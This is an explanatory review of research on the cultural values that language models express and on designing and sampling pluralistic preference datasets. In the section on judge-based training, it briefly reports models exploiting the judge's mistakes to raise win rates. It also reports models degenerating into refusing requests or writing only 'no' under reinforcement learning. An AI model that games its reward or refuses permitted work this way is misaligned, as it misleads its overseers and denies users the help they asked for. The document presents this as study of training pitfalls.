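Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, about as far as two quite different countries are from each other. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11 and passed on all ten questions, but it had the most extreme vertical score, so a model's answers may be consistent and still describe any human culture poorly.

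The 42% figure has two weaknesses. First, it comes from adding the two kinds of noise, which is deliberately strict. If they are independent, they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 1.3 in the example and a passing ratio of 0.81. Second, the "signal" is the difference between models, so a question on which all the models agree can fail even if their shared answer is far from that of most countries. If twelve models all put the acceptability of homosexuality at 9 or 10, the test could not tell them apart, even though all of them would clearly differ from a country whose average is 2.

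The failures therefore give more reason to doubt any ranking of individual models than to doubt their shared lean towards self-expression. Even if Mistral-7B's whole shift had been towards survival, it would still have scored about 1.25 on the survival versus self-expression axis. On average, both the friendly and the combative tones pushed the models further towards self-expression.

Survey questions may even understate the lean. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the map's questions into dilemmas with two options, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones for the question about religion. They recorded the probability that three small open models assigned to each option, which avoids refusals and noncommittal answers. All three models scored more secular-rational and more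 self-expressive than on the direct questions. But the dilemmas are an imperfect substitute for the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their choices matched their survey answers to a statistically significant degree on only six of the ten topics.

### Do models from different countries give different answers?

If Chinese-made models gave typically Chinese answers, a designer could get varied candidate responses by mixing models from several countries. Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) report such a contrast in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*. They gave 200 prompts to GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, and scored the answers from −2 to +2 on two of Hofstede's dimensions. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for power distance, while ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. One prompt described an engineer who could lead a project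 that might make her career or help her team meet a deadline. GPT-4's advice was to protect most of her time for the project, and ERNIE Bot's was to help the team.

This is weak evidence, because the researchers asked each question only once and so could not tell a model's usual answer from a chance one. They also don't make clear which Chinese model they used, since their description of the method names both ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples.

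A larger test suggests the opposite. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's survey in English and Chinese to four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They told the models to answer as an American, as a Chinese person or as nobody in particular, and collected 20 completed surveys for each combination of model, language and instruction. Both DeepSeek models' answers were closer to the United States than to China in all six combinations of language and instruction. In English with no country named, DeepSeek-V3's answers were closer to the United States than GPT-5's were.

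GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States under those same conditions, which contradicts Fenech-Borg and colleagues, who describe it as strongly American. The two teams used different questions, and Luther and Brown set the models to answer with a lot of randomness, so neither result reliably shows GPT-4's values. We would expect such disagreement if measurements of individual models are as unreliable as Nguyen and Ahmad found.

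When Luther and Brown asked in Chinese, GPT-4.1's scores came close to China's, but those of DeepSeek's models and GPT-5 stayed closer to the United States'. Across all six models, switching from English to Chinese reduced the total distance from China by 15%, while telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person reduced it by 30%.

The largest study of language used real conversations instead of surveys. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) covers 309,815 conversations, in 20 languages, in which users gave one of three Claude models a subjective task. According to The Decoder, the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026. A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and reduced the marks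 to four axes.

Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who asked for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore form different opinions of how good it was. Differences between the three models were detectable but small. Opus 4.7 was 0.38 standard deviations more cautious than Sonnet 4.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet one about 61% of the time.

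These axes differ from the cultural map's. A warm answer can be secular or religious, so the results do not show that Claude is more traditional in Hindi. The four axes also capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. The Decoder adds that Anthropic could not fully rule out language bias in the labelling. A model that labels the same values differently in Hindi and English could produce a difference that isn't in Claude's answers.

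Zhang and colleagues found that changing the language of a prompt could shift models' answers along the map's axes. When 21 models answered everyday prompts in French, Italian or Portuguese, their answers mostly stayed in the same secular, self-expressive corner as in English. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's English introduction to an essay about Wikipedia mentions civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi version focuses on free access, accuracy and saving time. The Hindi text is also a plainer list, so the model's weaker Hindi may explain part of the change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing answers in another language and translating them back might produce more variety, but did not test this.

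### What annotators never get to choose

Annotators see written advice and explanations rather than survey answers, and a model's survey answers often don't match the values in its ordinary writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore studied the writing itself, giving the 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, the same everyday prompts as in their five-country survey of people. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the balanced answer from that survey, judging whether it was more traditional or more secular and whether it leaned more toward survival or self-expression.

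In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest model scores. People's scores rested on very few choices and left out every choice of the default answer, so this doesn't show that the other 59% dislike what models write.

The more useful figure for a designer is how often a set of candidate responses contains a particular kind of answer. Preference datasets usually offer up to four candidates, which a model writes independently of one another. In sets of four, at least one answer leaned traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one leaned towards survival values 30% of the time, averaged across the models. If each answer has the same probability p of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in a set of four is

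1 − (1 − p)⁴

A result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. Reaching 60% at that rate would take 23 candidates per prompt, far more than anyone would want to read. It would probably take even more in practice, because the few traditional answers are likely to cluster on the prompts that tend to elicit them.

Suppose a designer recruits 100 devout Nigerians and shows each one 20 sets of four answers. At 15% coverage, only 300 of their 2,000 choices include a traditional answer. The other 1,700 may show which tone or length they like, but not whether they want an answer that respects religion or parental authority. Recruiting more Nigerians would increase both totals but not change the proportion.

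Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, did not consistently increase the variety of values in its answers. For example, when a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o gave four answers at a high temperature that all began with "Of course!" and asked much the same question.

### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely, just as each ace dealt from a deck makes another ace less likely. They did this by asking one model to write all four answers at once and to make them "represent diverse values". For the procrastinating user, GPT-4o now offered a friendly chat, a conversation about the unfinished task, a push to work for five minutes, and the thought that life isn't all about productivity.

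Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction mentioned neither. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did by default. With the new method, the 100 Nigerians would see a traditional answer in about 1,200 of their 2,000 choices.

These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o's judgements matched human labels only 80 to 84% of the time on the traditional axis and 88 to 91% on the survival axis, depending on the language. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could start with more or less varied answers. About four in ten sets of answers still had no traditional answer.

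A set of answers can cover every pole and still miss some combinations of values. For example, it might contain one answer that is traditional and survival-oriented and three that are secular and self-expressive. It would have no answer for someone who is religious but puts great weight on personal freedom, a combination that fits the position of the United States on the map.

Dang and colleagues found that models tend to link the two axes in this way. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Pushing the models along one axis also moved them along the other, by 72 to 81% as much on average. The axes are also correlated across countries (0.47 in the survey data they used), so the models may be reproducing a real pattern. A designer who wants all four combinations would probably have to ask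 for each one explicitly and check the results.

### Can training pick up the missing preferences?

More varied candidates are only useful if a model can learn from people's choices among them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took about 5,500 opening prompts from PRISM, whose participants had often discussed their values, and paired them with three different sets of candidate responses:

- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote independently
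- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models
- four answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together, with the instruction to vary the values

They replaced PRISM's human choices with those of GPT-4o, which picked the most traditional answer. They repeated this for secular-rational, survival and self-expression values. GPT-4o applied the same preference every time, as an ideal recruit would, so any difference in the results had to come from the candidate answers. When the candidate answers were equally traditional, the researchers picked a winner arbitrarily, so a set of near-identical answers gave the model a random choice to learn from.

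The researchers used the choices to adapt two Llama models in four ways. The simplest was to put ten examples in the prompt. The others were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers and training favours those that score above the group's average. The judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's on about 600 new prompts. A win rate of 50% means no change.

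The table shows the win rates for the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, after DPO.

| Target values | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Using 21 models instead of one barely helped in this comparison, which suggests that combining models from different developers does little to vary the answers. Across all four methods and both model sizes, independent answers never produced a win rate above 68%. With varied answers, 18 of the 24 fine-tuned models reached about 70% or more, and the best reached 96%.

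Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as a rise from near chance to around 70 to 90%. That is fair for three of the four targets, but for secular-rational values, fine-tuning reached only 55 to 70%. The original models were already fairly secular, which may have left less room to improve, but they were also already self-expressive, and the self-expression target produced some of the largest gains. Putting examples in the prompt worked well only for self-expression.

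The same model, GPT-4o, chose the winning answers and graded the results, so the win rates are less impressive than they first appear. On 120 comparisons from PRISM, it scored 86% against the researchers' own labels for the traditional axis and 78% for the survival axis. A model could therefore raise its win rate partly by learning the judge's mistakes, such as rewarding any mention of family. Zhang and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a model can learn the judge's preferences at all, and that all three sets of candidates had the same judge. That is a good defence of comparing the three sets, but it doesn't show that devout people would prefer the "traditional" model.

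A model can also score high while giving useless answers. During reinforcement learning on the independent answers, some models trained towards traditional or survival values began refusing requests or writing only "no". One DPO model trained towards self-expression began counting upwards. The researchers prevented this by penalising departures from the original model more heavily, setting the penalty's strength separately for different runs.

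The targets were unrealistic too. The judge always chose the answer nearest one end of an axis, but a real person might want religious comfort after a death and a strictly scientific answer about vaccines. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend building models that always favor one end. They used extreme targets because a method that cannot learn even these broad preferences is unlikely to learn finer ones. They acknowledge that this makes their evidence against independent answers stronger than their evidence for the alternative. They did not measure whether varied answers also help a model learn preferences that the map leaves out, such as how much to defer to a boss.

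### The resulting dataset

Community Alignment applies the method with human annotators. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three varied answers and one default answer, and in later turns among four varied ones. The instructions to the model banned openings such as "From Y perspective", so that annotators would judge the answer rather than a label. Some prompts were written by individual annotators and others were shared among them, and at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. This lets researchers see disagreement about the same set of answers, which they can't do with PRISM because only one person judged each prompt. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and people explained 44% of their choices in writing.

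The shared prompts cover subjects such as travel, careers and creative writing. When the researchers used a model to draft them, they told it to avoid topics including politics, health and human rights. This removed some of the subjects on which people's values are most likely to conflict. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to talk about religion, politics, family or anything else important to them. These prompts could make up for the missing subjects, but different people judged different questions, which makes their preferences harder to compare.

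Recruitment was uneven even within the five countries. In India, 69% of the 1,192 annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the company managing the work checked written explanations in English. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches target figures for age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. More than 70% of the Indians in that subset had a degree. A designer who recruited by map position would face the same obstacles, because a quota for survival-oriented Indians could easily fill with young graduates who speak English.

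In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the dataset to train a separate model for each of the five countries, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. For each choice, another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote an explanation of why someone of the annotator's age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics might have made it. The explanations drew on five theories, including Hofstede's dimensions and Schwartz's values. Each country's model first learned from the chosen answers and then, through DPO, from pairs of answers with their explanations attached. Training did not reward the models for reproducing the explanations, but in use each model writes an explanation before it answers.

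Dey and colleagues compared the models' answers with human data on personality, cultural norms, values and morality. On average, the country models scored 8.59% better than the best alternative. This is a relative gain, so it would raise a score of 0.64 to about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tests that included PRISM, the country models also predicted people's choices 5.19% better than a leading general-purpose reward model.

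This is encouraging evidence that the dataset contains something useful about the five populations, but the annotators' data may not fully account for the result. The explanations are a model's guesses, and may include its own stereotypes of, say, an older Brazilian woman with conservative politics. Dey and colleagues also grouped people by nationality, while accepting that people within a country differ. Training one model on annotators from several countries who made similar choices would test more directly whether shared values are a better basis for grouping people than nationality.

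## Can existing survey answers be turned into preference data?

Community Alignment leaves out Africa, East Asia and the Middle East, where the teams behind the Inglehart–Welzel map have already interviewed representative samples. Their latest complete round covered 92 countries, mostly face to face and in widely spoken local languages, which no preference project could afford. But the respondents answered questions about things like the importance of family and weren't asked to choose between two chatbot answers, so a designer has to convert their answers before using them for tuning.

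### Training on the questions themselves

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) made the simplest conversion in *CultureLLM*. They took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, used GPT-4 to reword each in several ways, and paired every version with a culture's average answer. Fine-tuning a model on the result cost about $6. The drawback is that one average represents everyone in a culture. The average for Arabic culture combined Jordan and Iraq, so the model could learn nothing about disagreements among Jordanians.

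In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn from such training. They tuned ten copies of a model, each on the survey answers of one culture, and had every copy judge whether texts from all ten cultures were offensive. If the training had worked as intended, the Korean copy would have done best on Korean texts. They divided each copy's result on its own culture by the best result any copy achieved on that culture, then averaged these ratios, so a score of 1 means that every copy did best on its own culture. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76. Adding short scenarios about everyday etiquette to the training data raised this to 0.89 and helped two other models slightly, but adding Wikipedia articles as well removed the gain in all three.

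Training a model on survey answers can also change its behaviour outside surveys. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports such changes after tuning models on ratings of Schwartz's ten values, but the size of the changes depended heavily on the model and the value.

### One respondent's route into the data

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to keep individual respondents and put their answers in context. One example is a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education who lives in a medium-sized city.

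Her survey answers fall into 59 groups of questions that interviewers asked together, such as how important family, work and leisure are. Two of the researchers sorted the groups using a distinction from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave, descriptive beliefs concern how the world is (such as whether elections are fair), and primitive beliefs include basic convictions such as belief in God. The two researchers agreed on about 80% of the groups. They kept the 35 that either of them had called prescriptive, added six after a second look and dropped the other 18, leaving 41.

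The filter removes questions that have little to do with advice, but it may also remove some that matter, such as the question about the importance of God. That question has the highest loading on the map's vertical axis, and a person's faith surely affects what they want to hear after a death in the family.

A language model then receives the woman's demographic details and her answers to one group of questions, with instructions to invent five specific situations in which she might ask an AI for advice. For each situation, it writes a short answer that fits her survey answers and another that goes against them. A second prompt expands both into full replies. In one situation, her coworkers are planning an unofficial strike because their factory has had two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred reply advises her not to join and to report the danger to the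 company or a government agency. The rejected reply argues that management can't fire everyone and that staying silent is also dangerous.

This solves the problem of candidate responses that are all alike, because the two replies disagree by design, but it also introduces guesswork. The dilemma evidently comes from survey questions about protest, in which interviewers ask whether people have joined, might join or would never join an unofficial strike. The respondent presumably said she never would. But someone who refuses to strike because she needs the wages may still want an assistant that takes the strikers' side. The model supplied the reasons in the preferred reply, and the respondent never saw either reply.

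The closest evidence on whether she would have agreed comes from Dang and colleagues, who had 65 Vietnamese people answer both survey questions and dilemmas. People's survey answers about God and respect for authority predicted their choices in the dilemmas fairly well, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.58. The correlation was only 0.13 for signing petitions, the topic nearest to strikes. A designer could test PLURAL's method more directly by giving new volunteers the survey, generating dilemmas from their answers, and checking which replies they choose.

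All the text is in English because Agarwal and colleagues wanted to separate values from language. Some of them had already found that six models built for Indian languages were no closer to Indian values than six global models (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026, *Fluent but Foreign*). But using only English leaves out whatever a Hindi speaker would express differently in Hindi.

### Two thousand people

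The released data covers 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 comparisons, but five dilemmas per person for each of 41 question groups would give at most 410,000.

Each country's sample was drawn in proportion to its population by sex, four age bands and three levels of education. Simulations showed that 100 people per country were enough. In at least 99% of random draws for every country, fewer than 5% of the sample would have had to change demographic group to match the national mix exactly.

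The sample was not stratified by position on the map or any other measure of values. Sex, age and education leave most differences in values unexplained, so which opinions enter the sample depends largely on chance. If 3% of a country holds a view, a random sample of 100 people will include three who hold it on average, but has about a 5% chance of including none.

The map did influence the choice of countries. After picking Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe for their tests, the researchers repeatedly added a country from whichever cultural zone had the fewest countries. Every zone ended up with two or three. But the three in the African-Islamic zone are Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe, so the data includes nobody from the Middle East, North Africa or West Africa. The same method could cover all 92 countries at a higher cost.

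### What survives the conversion

To check that the generated text still reflected national differences, Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of the five test countries a person came from. Using the survey answers, it was right for 89.4% of 500 people, compared with 20% for random guessing. Dozens of answers together are a good clue to nationality, even though a single answer is usually a poor one.

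They then used a model to turn each generated reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the rejected reply from the preferred one, and averaged the differences for each person. With this data, the classifier was right 78.0% of the time.

Much of the national signal therefore remained, but some of it may not have come from the respondents. The model that wrote the dilemmas was given each person's country. It could have written preferred replies that put harmony first for Japanese respondents, whatever their survey answers, which would make Japan easier to recognise. Subtracting the rejected reply removes local details that appear in both replies, but not a stereotype that appears only in the preferred one. Generating dilemmas from a Brazilian's answers while labelling the respondent as Japanese would show how much the label contributes.

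The amount of variety within each country also closely matched the survey's. That comparison covers only the overall pattern of differences, so the match could be just as close if the wrong people disagreed with each other. The researchers read 50 examples and judged 98% faithful to the respondent's answers. They also found occasional errors, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

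### Five countries, five similar models

Agarwal and colleagues next used DPO to tune a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They tested the copies against GLOBE, a 2004 study that surveyed about 17,000 middle managers and scored 62 societies from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, including power distance and assertiveness. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had turned this framework into 900 open-ended questions for models, such as whether employees' bonuses should depend on merit or be equal. People wrote 90 of the questions and GPT-4 wrote 810. Another model rates each answer from 1 to 7, and the error is the average gap between the tuned copy's scores and the country's across the nine dimensions.

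Tuning reduced the error in all five countries, by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India, where it fell from 1.304 to 0.943). Telling the untuned model where the user was from reduced it by at most 6.3%. For India, the researchers also compared about 5,000 examples based on survey answers with a similar number based on invented personas. The survey examples reduced the error by 18.1% and the persona examples by 7.0%. This is the best evidence that real answers add something the generating models could not supply alone, but it is weakened because the researchers found the personas by searching for the text "india", which also matches "Indiana".

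The tuned models were still much more alike than the countries. On average, the GLOBE profiles of two countries differ by 0.494 points per dimension, while those of two tuned models differ by 0.089, so the models kept about 18% of the variation between countries.

Most of the reduction in error also seems to come from what all five models learned in common. If a model tuned for another country differs from the Indian one by the average 0.089, its error against India's profile can be no more than 0.943 + 0.089, or 1.032, which is still 21% lower than the untuned model's. Training on a different country's answers would therefore typically have produced at least three quarters of the improvement for India.

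Some of this loss comes from the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. These percentages are approximate because managers' questionnaire answers and a model's rated essays may not vary to the same degree even when the underlying values do.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found a related loss of variation within countries. The models read a short description of a real survey respondent, including the person's leanings on the map's two axes, and predicted how the person had answered other questions. Tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on survey answers with DPO raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%. But the standard deviation of its predictions, averaged across questions and countries, fell from 64% to 50% of the standard deviation of the real answers. After tuning,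 it was 73% for the United States and 11% for Nigeria.

Some narrowing is normal, since best guesses vary less than people do. Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesser would keep about 31% of the variation on average, so the model treated Nigerians as more alike than even a short description justifies. Most of the gap between Western countries and the rest appeared before the survey training, during the supervised fine-tuning that turned the base model into an assistant, so better survey data may not be enough to close it. One family of smaller models showed almost no such gap.

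PLURAL's check on variety within countries covered the dataset but not the tuned models. Each model learned from 100 people who often disagreed, and DPO could easily have exaggerated the majority's view.

### What the evaluators judged

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific. Each person read ten dilemmas, each with one answer from the PLURAL-tuned model and one from a comparison model, and chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. Participants did not know which model wrote which answer. The table shows the estimated probability that they chose the PLURAL-tuned model's answer.

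| Comparison model | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| Llama tuned on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested | 57% |

The preference for the PLURAL-tuned model over the untuned model was statistically significant in India and Japan but not in Brazil. Its preference over the model tuned on Community Alignment was significant only in India. PLURAL achieved that result with about a third as many Indian training examples and no new annotators, which is impressive. But its examples are dilemmas with replies that take sides, much like the test questions, while Community Alignment consists of ordinary conversations. The researchers also picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference might be weaker in everyday use.

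An answer can also seem typical of a country because of a local detail. In a dilemma about planning a family reunion, the untuned model suggested a recurring date, while the PLURAL-tuned model suggested a WhatsApp group, which an evaluator called "quintessentially Indian". Judging models by what is typical is common. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 cultural tests for language models and found that 97.1% focused on majority views.

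Evaluators also said which answer was closer to their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues report only the judgements about the country. They argue that their sample is too small to estimate a population's personal values. It was also unrepresentative: 52 of the 68 Indian evaluators were under 30 and 53 were men. Judgements about the country depend less on the evaluators' own opinions, but they don't show which model the evaluators would rather use. One person in Japan wrote that society there emphasises harmony but they personally cared more about individual expression. A model tuned to give the typical Japanese answer could suit that person worse than the untuned one.

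## How would a sample be stratified along continuous value dimensions?

PLURAL's sampling plan balanced sex, age and education within each country but did not control for people's values. A designer can control for them with stratified sampling, which means dividing a population into groups, or strata, and recruiting a set number of people from each. The Inglehart–Welzel map allows three versions: picking countries from different parts of the map, screening individual volunteers with its ten questions, or recruiting by ordinary demographics and weighting the sample afterwards to correct its mix of values. All three require dividing the map's continuous scales into ranges.

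### Where to cut

Cutting a scale into strata loses information because it treats everyone in a stratum as alike. The share of variance explained measures how much information is kept. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018) worked out the best possible result for a scale on which people follow a bell curve, in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*. They looked for the set of points that minimises the average squared distance between each person and the nearest point. People nearest to the same point form one stratum, so each boundary lies halfway between two neighbouring points. The table is derived from their figures.

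| Strata | Best cuts, in standard deviations from the average | People in each stratum | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50%, 50% | 64% |
| 3 | −0.61, 0.61 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% |
| 4 | −0.98, 0, 0.98 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% |
| 5 | −1.24, −0.38, 0.38, 1.24 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% |

Eubank (1982) showed in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* that this is the same problem the statistician Tore Dalenius posed in 1950 about choosing strata for a survey. Real survey scores don't follow a perfect bell curve, but a designer can still find good cuts by starting with rough ones, calculating the average score in each stratum, moving each cut halfway between the averages on either side, and repeating until the cuts stop moving. On the map that Tao and colleagues rebuilt, dividing each axis into three strata as if scores followed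 a bell curve would put the cuts at about −0.7 and 1.5 horizontally and −1.0 and 1.0 vertically.

Two well-placed groups keep almost two thirds of the variance on an axis, so the main fault of an East–West split may be where it divides societies, rather than its having only two groups. Among the 64 societies discussed earlier, the narrower Western label explained 58% of the variance in self-expression values, close to the maximum in the table, but only 8% in secular-rational values. If the prompts were mostly about religion, a designer could do far better with two groups by putting Japan, China and Sweden in one and the United States, India and Nigeria in the other.

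An off-centre cut also loses much of the information about how individuals differ. If the countries usually called Western have about a tenth of the world's people, and those people were exactly the top tenth on an axis, the split would explain only 34% of the variance between individuals on that axis.

The number of groups matters when a designer cares about both axes. If the axes are uncorrelated and equally spread out, one straight cut through the map in any direction explains at most 32% of the total variance. The narrower Western label explains an average of 33% across the two axes, so it does about as well as the best single cut. Cutting each axis once gives four cells and explains 64% of the variance on each axis. Cutting each axis twice gives nine cells and explains 81%.

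Those percentages describe people's scores on the map, while a preference dataset records choices between answers. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), which is about testing computer processors, notes that the best variable to stratify on is the one being measured or, failing that, one closely correlated with it. If an axis correlates at 0.5 with a particular choice, it explains 25% of the variance in that choice. Two strata along that axis then explain 16% and five explain 23%, so the extra strata add little and leave far fewer people in each. A designer might do better by running a pilot and grouping people by the answers they chose. The pilot should use different prompts from the main study, because forming strata from the same choices being analysed makes the results look more certain than they are.

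### Choosing countries spread over the map

To sample by country, a designer lists every country with its coordinates, divides the map into cells, and draws one or more countries from each cell. The designer then recruits a sample in each chosen country that matches its population on age, sex, education and region. Agarwal and colleagues did something similar when they chose most of PLURAL's countries evenly across the map's cultural zones. A designer could also skip the cells and pick countries as far apart on the map as possible, but each chosen country would then represent its neighbours, which still divides the map into regions.

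This plan requires no intrusive questions about God or homosexuality, and the coordinates are free. Most of the expense comes from adding countries. PLURAL's 20 countries have 17 languages, counting one main language for each country, and each language would need translated prompts, answers and instructions, along with staff who can check the work. A poor translation can also make people in two countries appear to disagree about values when they only read different sentences.

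Zhang and colleagues paid their Community Alignment annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country, while Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators on Prolific $8 an hour. At these rates, one hour's work from 3,000 people would cost between $24,000 and $270,000.

Some countries may be impossible to reach through an online panel at any of these prices. Agarwal and colleagues tuned models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not test them with people there because Prolific had too few participants, even though each comparison elsewhere had needed only 31 to 40 evaluators per country. Replacing Zimbabwe with a country that has a bigger panel would keep the map nominally covered, but the replacement's annotators may be unusually urban, young and fluent in English.

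The plan has a statistical weakness as well. People in the same country resemble each other somewhat, so the 150th Brazilian adds less to an estimate of the world average than the first person from a new country. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, give a formula for the resulting increase in variance, which survey researchers call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × r

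Here b is the number of people sampled per country, and r measures how alike people in the same country are, roughly the share of variance that country explains. Dividing the total number of people sampled by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise.

Suppose a designer recruits 150 people in each of 20 randomly chosen countries, and country explains 15% of the variance in a choice. The design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.15, or 23.4, so the 3,000 people estimate the average across all countries about as precisely as 128 independently sampled people would. Recruiting 75 people in each of 40 countries would raise that number to about 248. Keeping 20 countries but drawing them from cells of the map would give the same improvement if the cells accounted for half of the variance between countries.

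This doesn't matter if the designer only wants to compare the 20 countries with each other, since 150 people per country give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The formula also assumes that countries are drawn at random. If a designer picks them because they are cheap to survey or familiar, there is no reliable way to calculate the error.

### Screening people with the ten questions

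National averages hide most disagreement between individuals, so a designer might ignore nationality and select people by their own answers. The procedure would be:

1. Ask every volunteer the map's ten questions, worded as in the survey.
2. Standardise the answers with the averages and standard deviations of the full international survey, and use its loadings to calculate each person's two scores. Using the volunteers' own averages would let a panel of secular graduates define the middle of the map.
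3. Place each person in a cell of the grid.
4. Admit people until a cell is full, then turn away anyone else who belongs in it.
5. Look up each cell's true share of the population in the survey, for use in weighting.

With nine cells and 3,000 places, each cell needs 333 people. If the axes are uncorrelated, about 7% of people fall in each corner cell, so a designer would have to screen some 4,600 people to fill one. If the panel leans secular and only 2% of its members belong in the traditional, survival-oriented corner, the designer would have to screen nearly 17,000. At three minutes each and $8 an hour, that would cost under $7,000. The harder part is finding a panel that large, particularly in the countries where most people in that corner live.

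A panel may also lack the people the designer is screening for. Kalton and Anderson describe the same problem in telephone surveys. Only about 7% of American households could not be reached by telephone in the 1980s, but those households were disproportionately poor, Southern and headed by people under 35. Telephone samples also under-represented deaf people. People who put economic security first are probably less likely than others to use an online research platform, and those who do may be unusual in other ways.

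Screening costs less when the people a designer wants live close together. Kalton and Anderson consider a group that makes up 5% of a population, with half its members living in districts that contain 5% of the population. If screening a person costs as much as interviewing one, the best plan samples those districts about four times as heavily as the rest, which reduces the variance of the group's average by 28%. The reduction is much smaller when the group is spread more evenly. A designer looking for devout people could recruit in religious regions, though devout people there may hold different views from those in secular cities.

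The ten questions may also put people in the wrong cell, because one volunteer's careless or unstable answers do not cancel out as they would in a national average. If scores follow a bell curve and each correlates at 0.8 with the person's settled outlook, a cut at the middle would put about 80% of people on the correct side. With both axes cut and the errors independent, only about 63% would land in the correct cell of the four. Kalton and Anderson warn that errors on several screening questions can add up to serious misclassification.

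The error is largest for extreme scores, where the designer most wants accuracy. With the same correlation, someone who scores 1.5 standard deviations from the average would typically have a settled outlook only 1.2 from it, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. A corner cell would therefore contain many people who are more moderate than their answers suggested. Volunteers might also guess which answers lead to paid work.

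Medical surveys use a two-stage method that could work here. A cheap test lets in doubtful cases, and a careful one follows. One study of deafness in children tested hearing at home first, and accepted a milder loss there than in the later laboratory examination. Kalton and Anderson report the statistician W. Edwards Deming's advice that the careful stage should cost at least six times as much per person as the cheap one, and preferably 40 times or more. They also report that the cheap test must miss few true cases, which for a small group means no more than about a quarter of them. A designer could admit everyone near a boundary and repeat the ten questions on another day before assigning cells. This would reduce random error, but would not help if people in different countries understand a question differently.

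The full screening questionnaire may not be usable everywhere, since Daryani and colleagues had to leave out three of its ten questions for Egypt. Even where people can answer freely, a company that stores named annotators' views on religion and sexuality has a serious duty to protect them.

A designer could fill every cell of the grid from a large enough American panel. But a traditional American and a traditional Nigerian may want different advice about parents, money or the police. Stratifying by country as well would prevent Americans from standing in for people elsewhere, but 20 countries with nine cells each make 180 strata, with about 17 people in each.

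### Recruiting by demographics and adjusting afterwards

The cheapest plan is to recruit in the usual way and correct the balance later. The designer sets quotas for age, sex, education and region, asks everyone the ten questions at some point, and turns nobody away because of their values. Each person then gets a weight:

weight = stratum's share of the population / stratum's share of the sample

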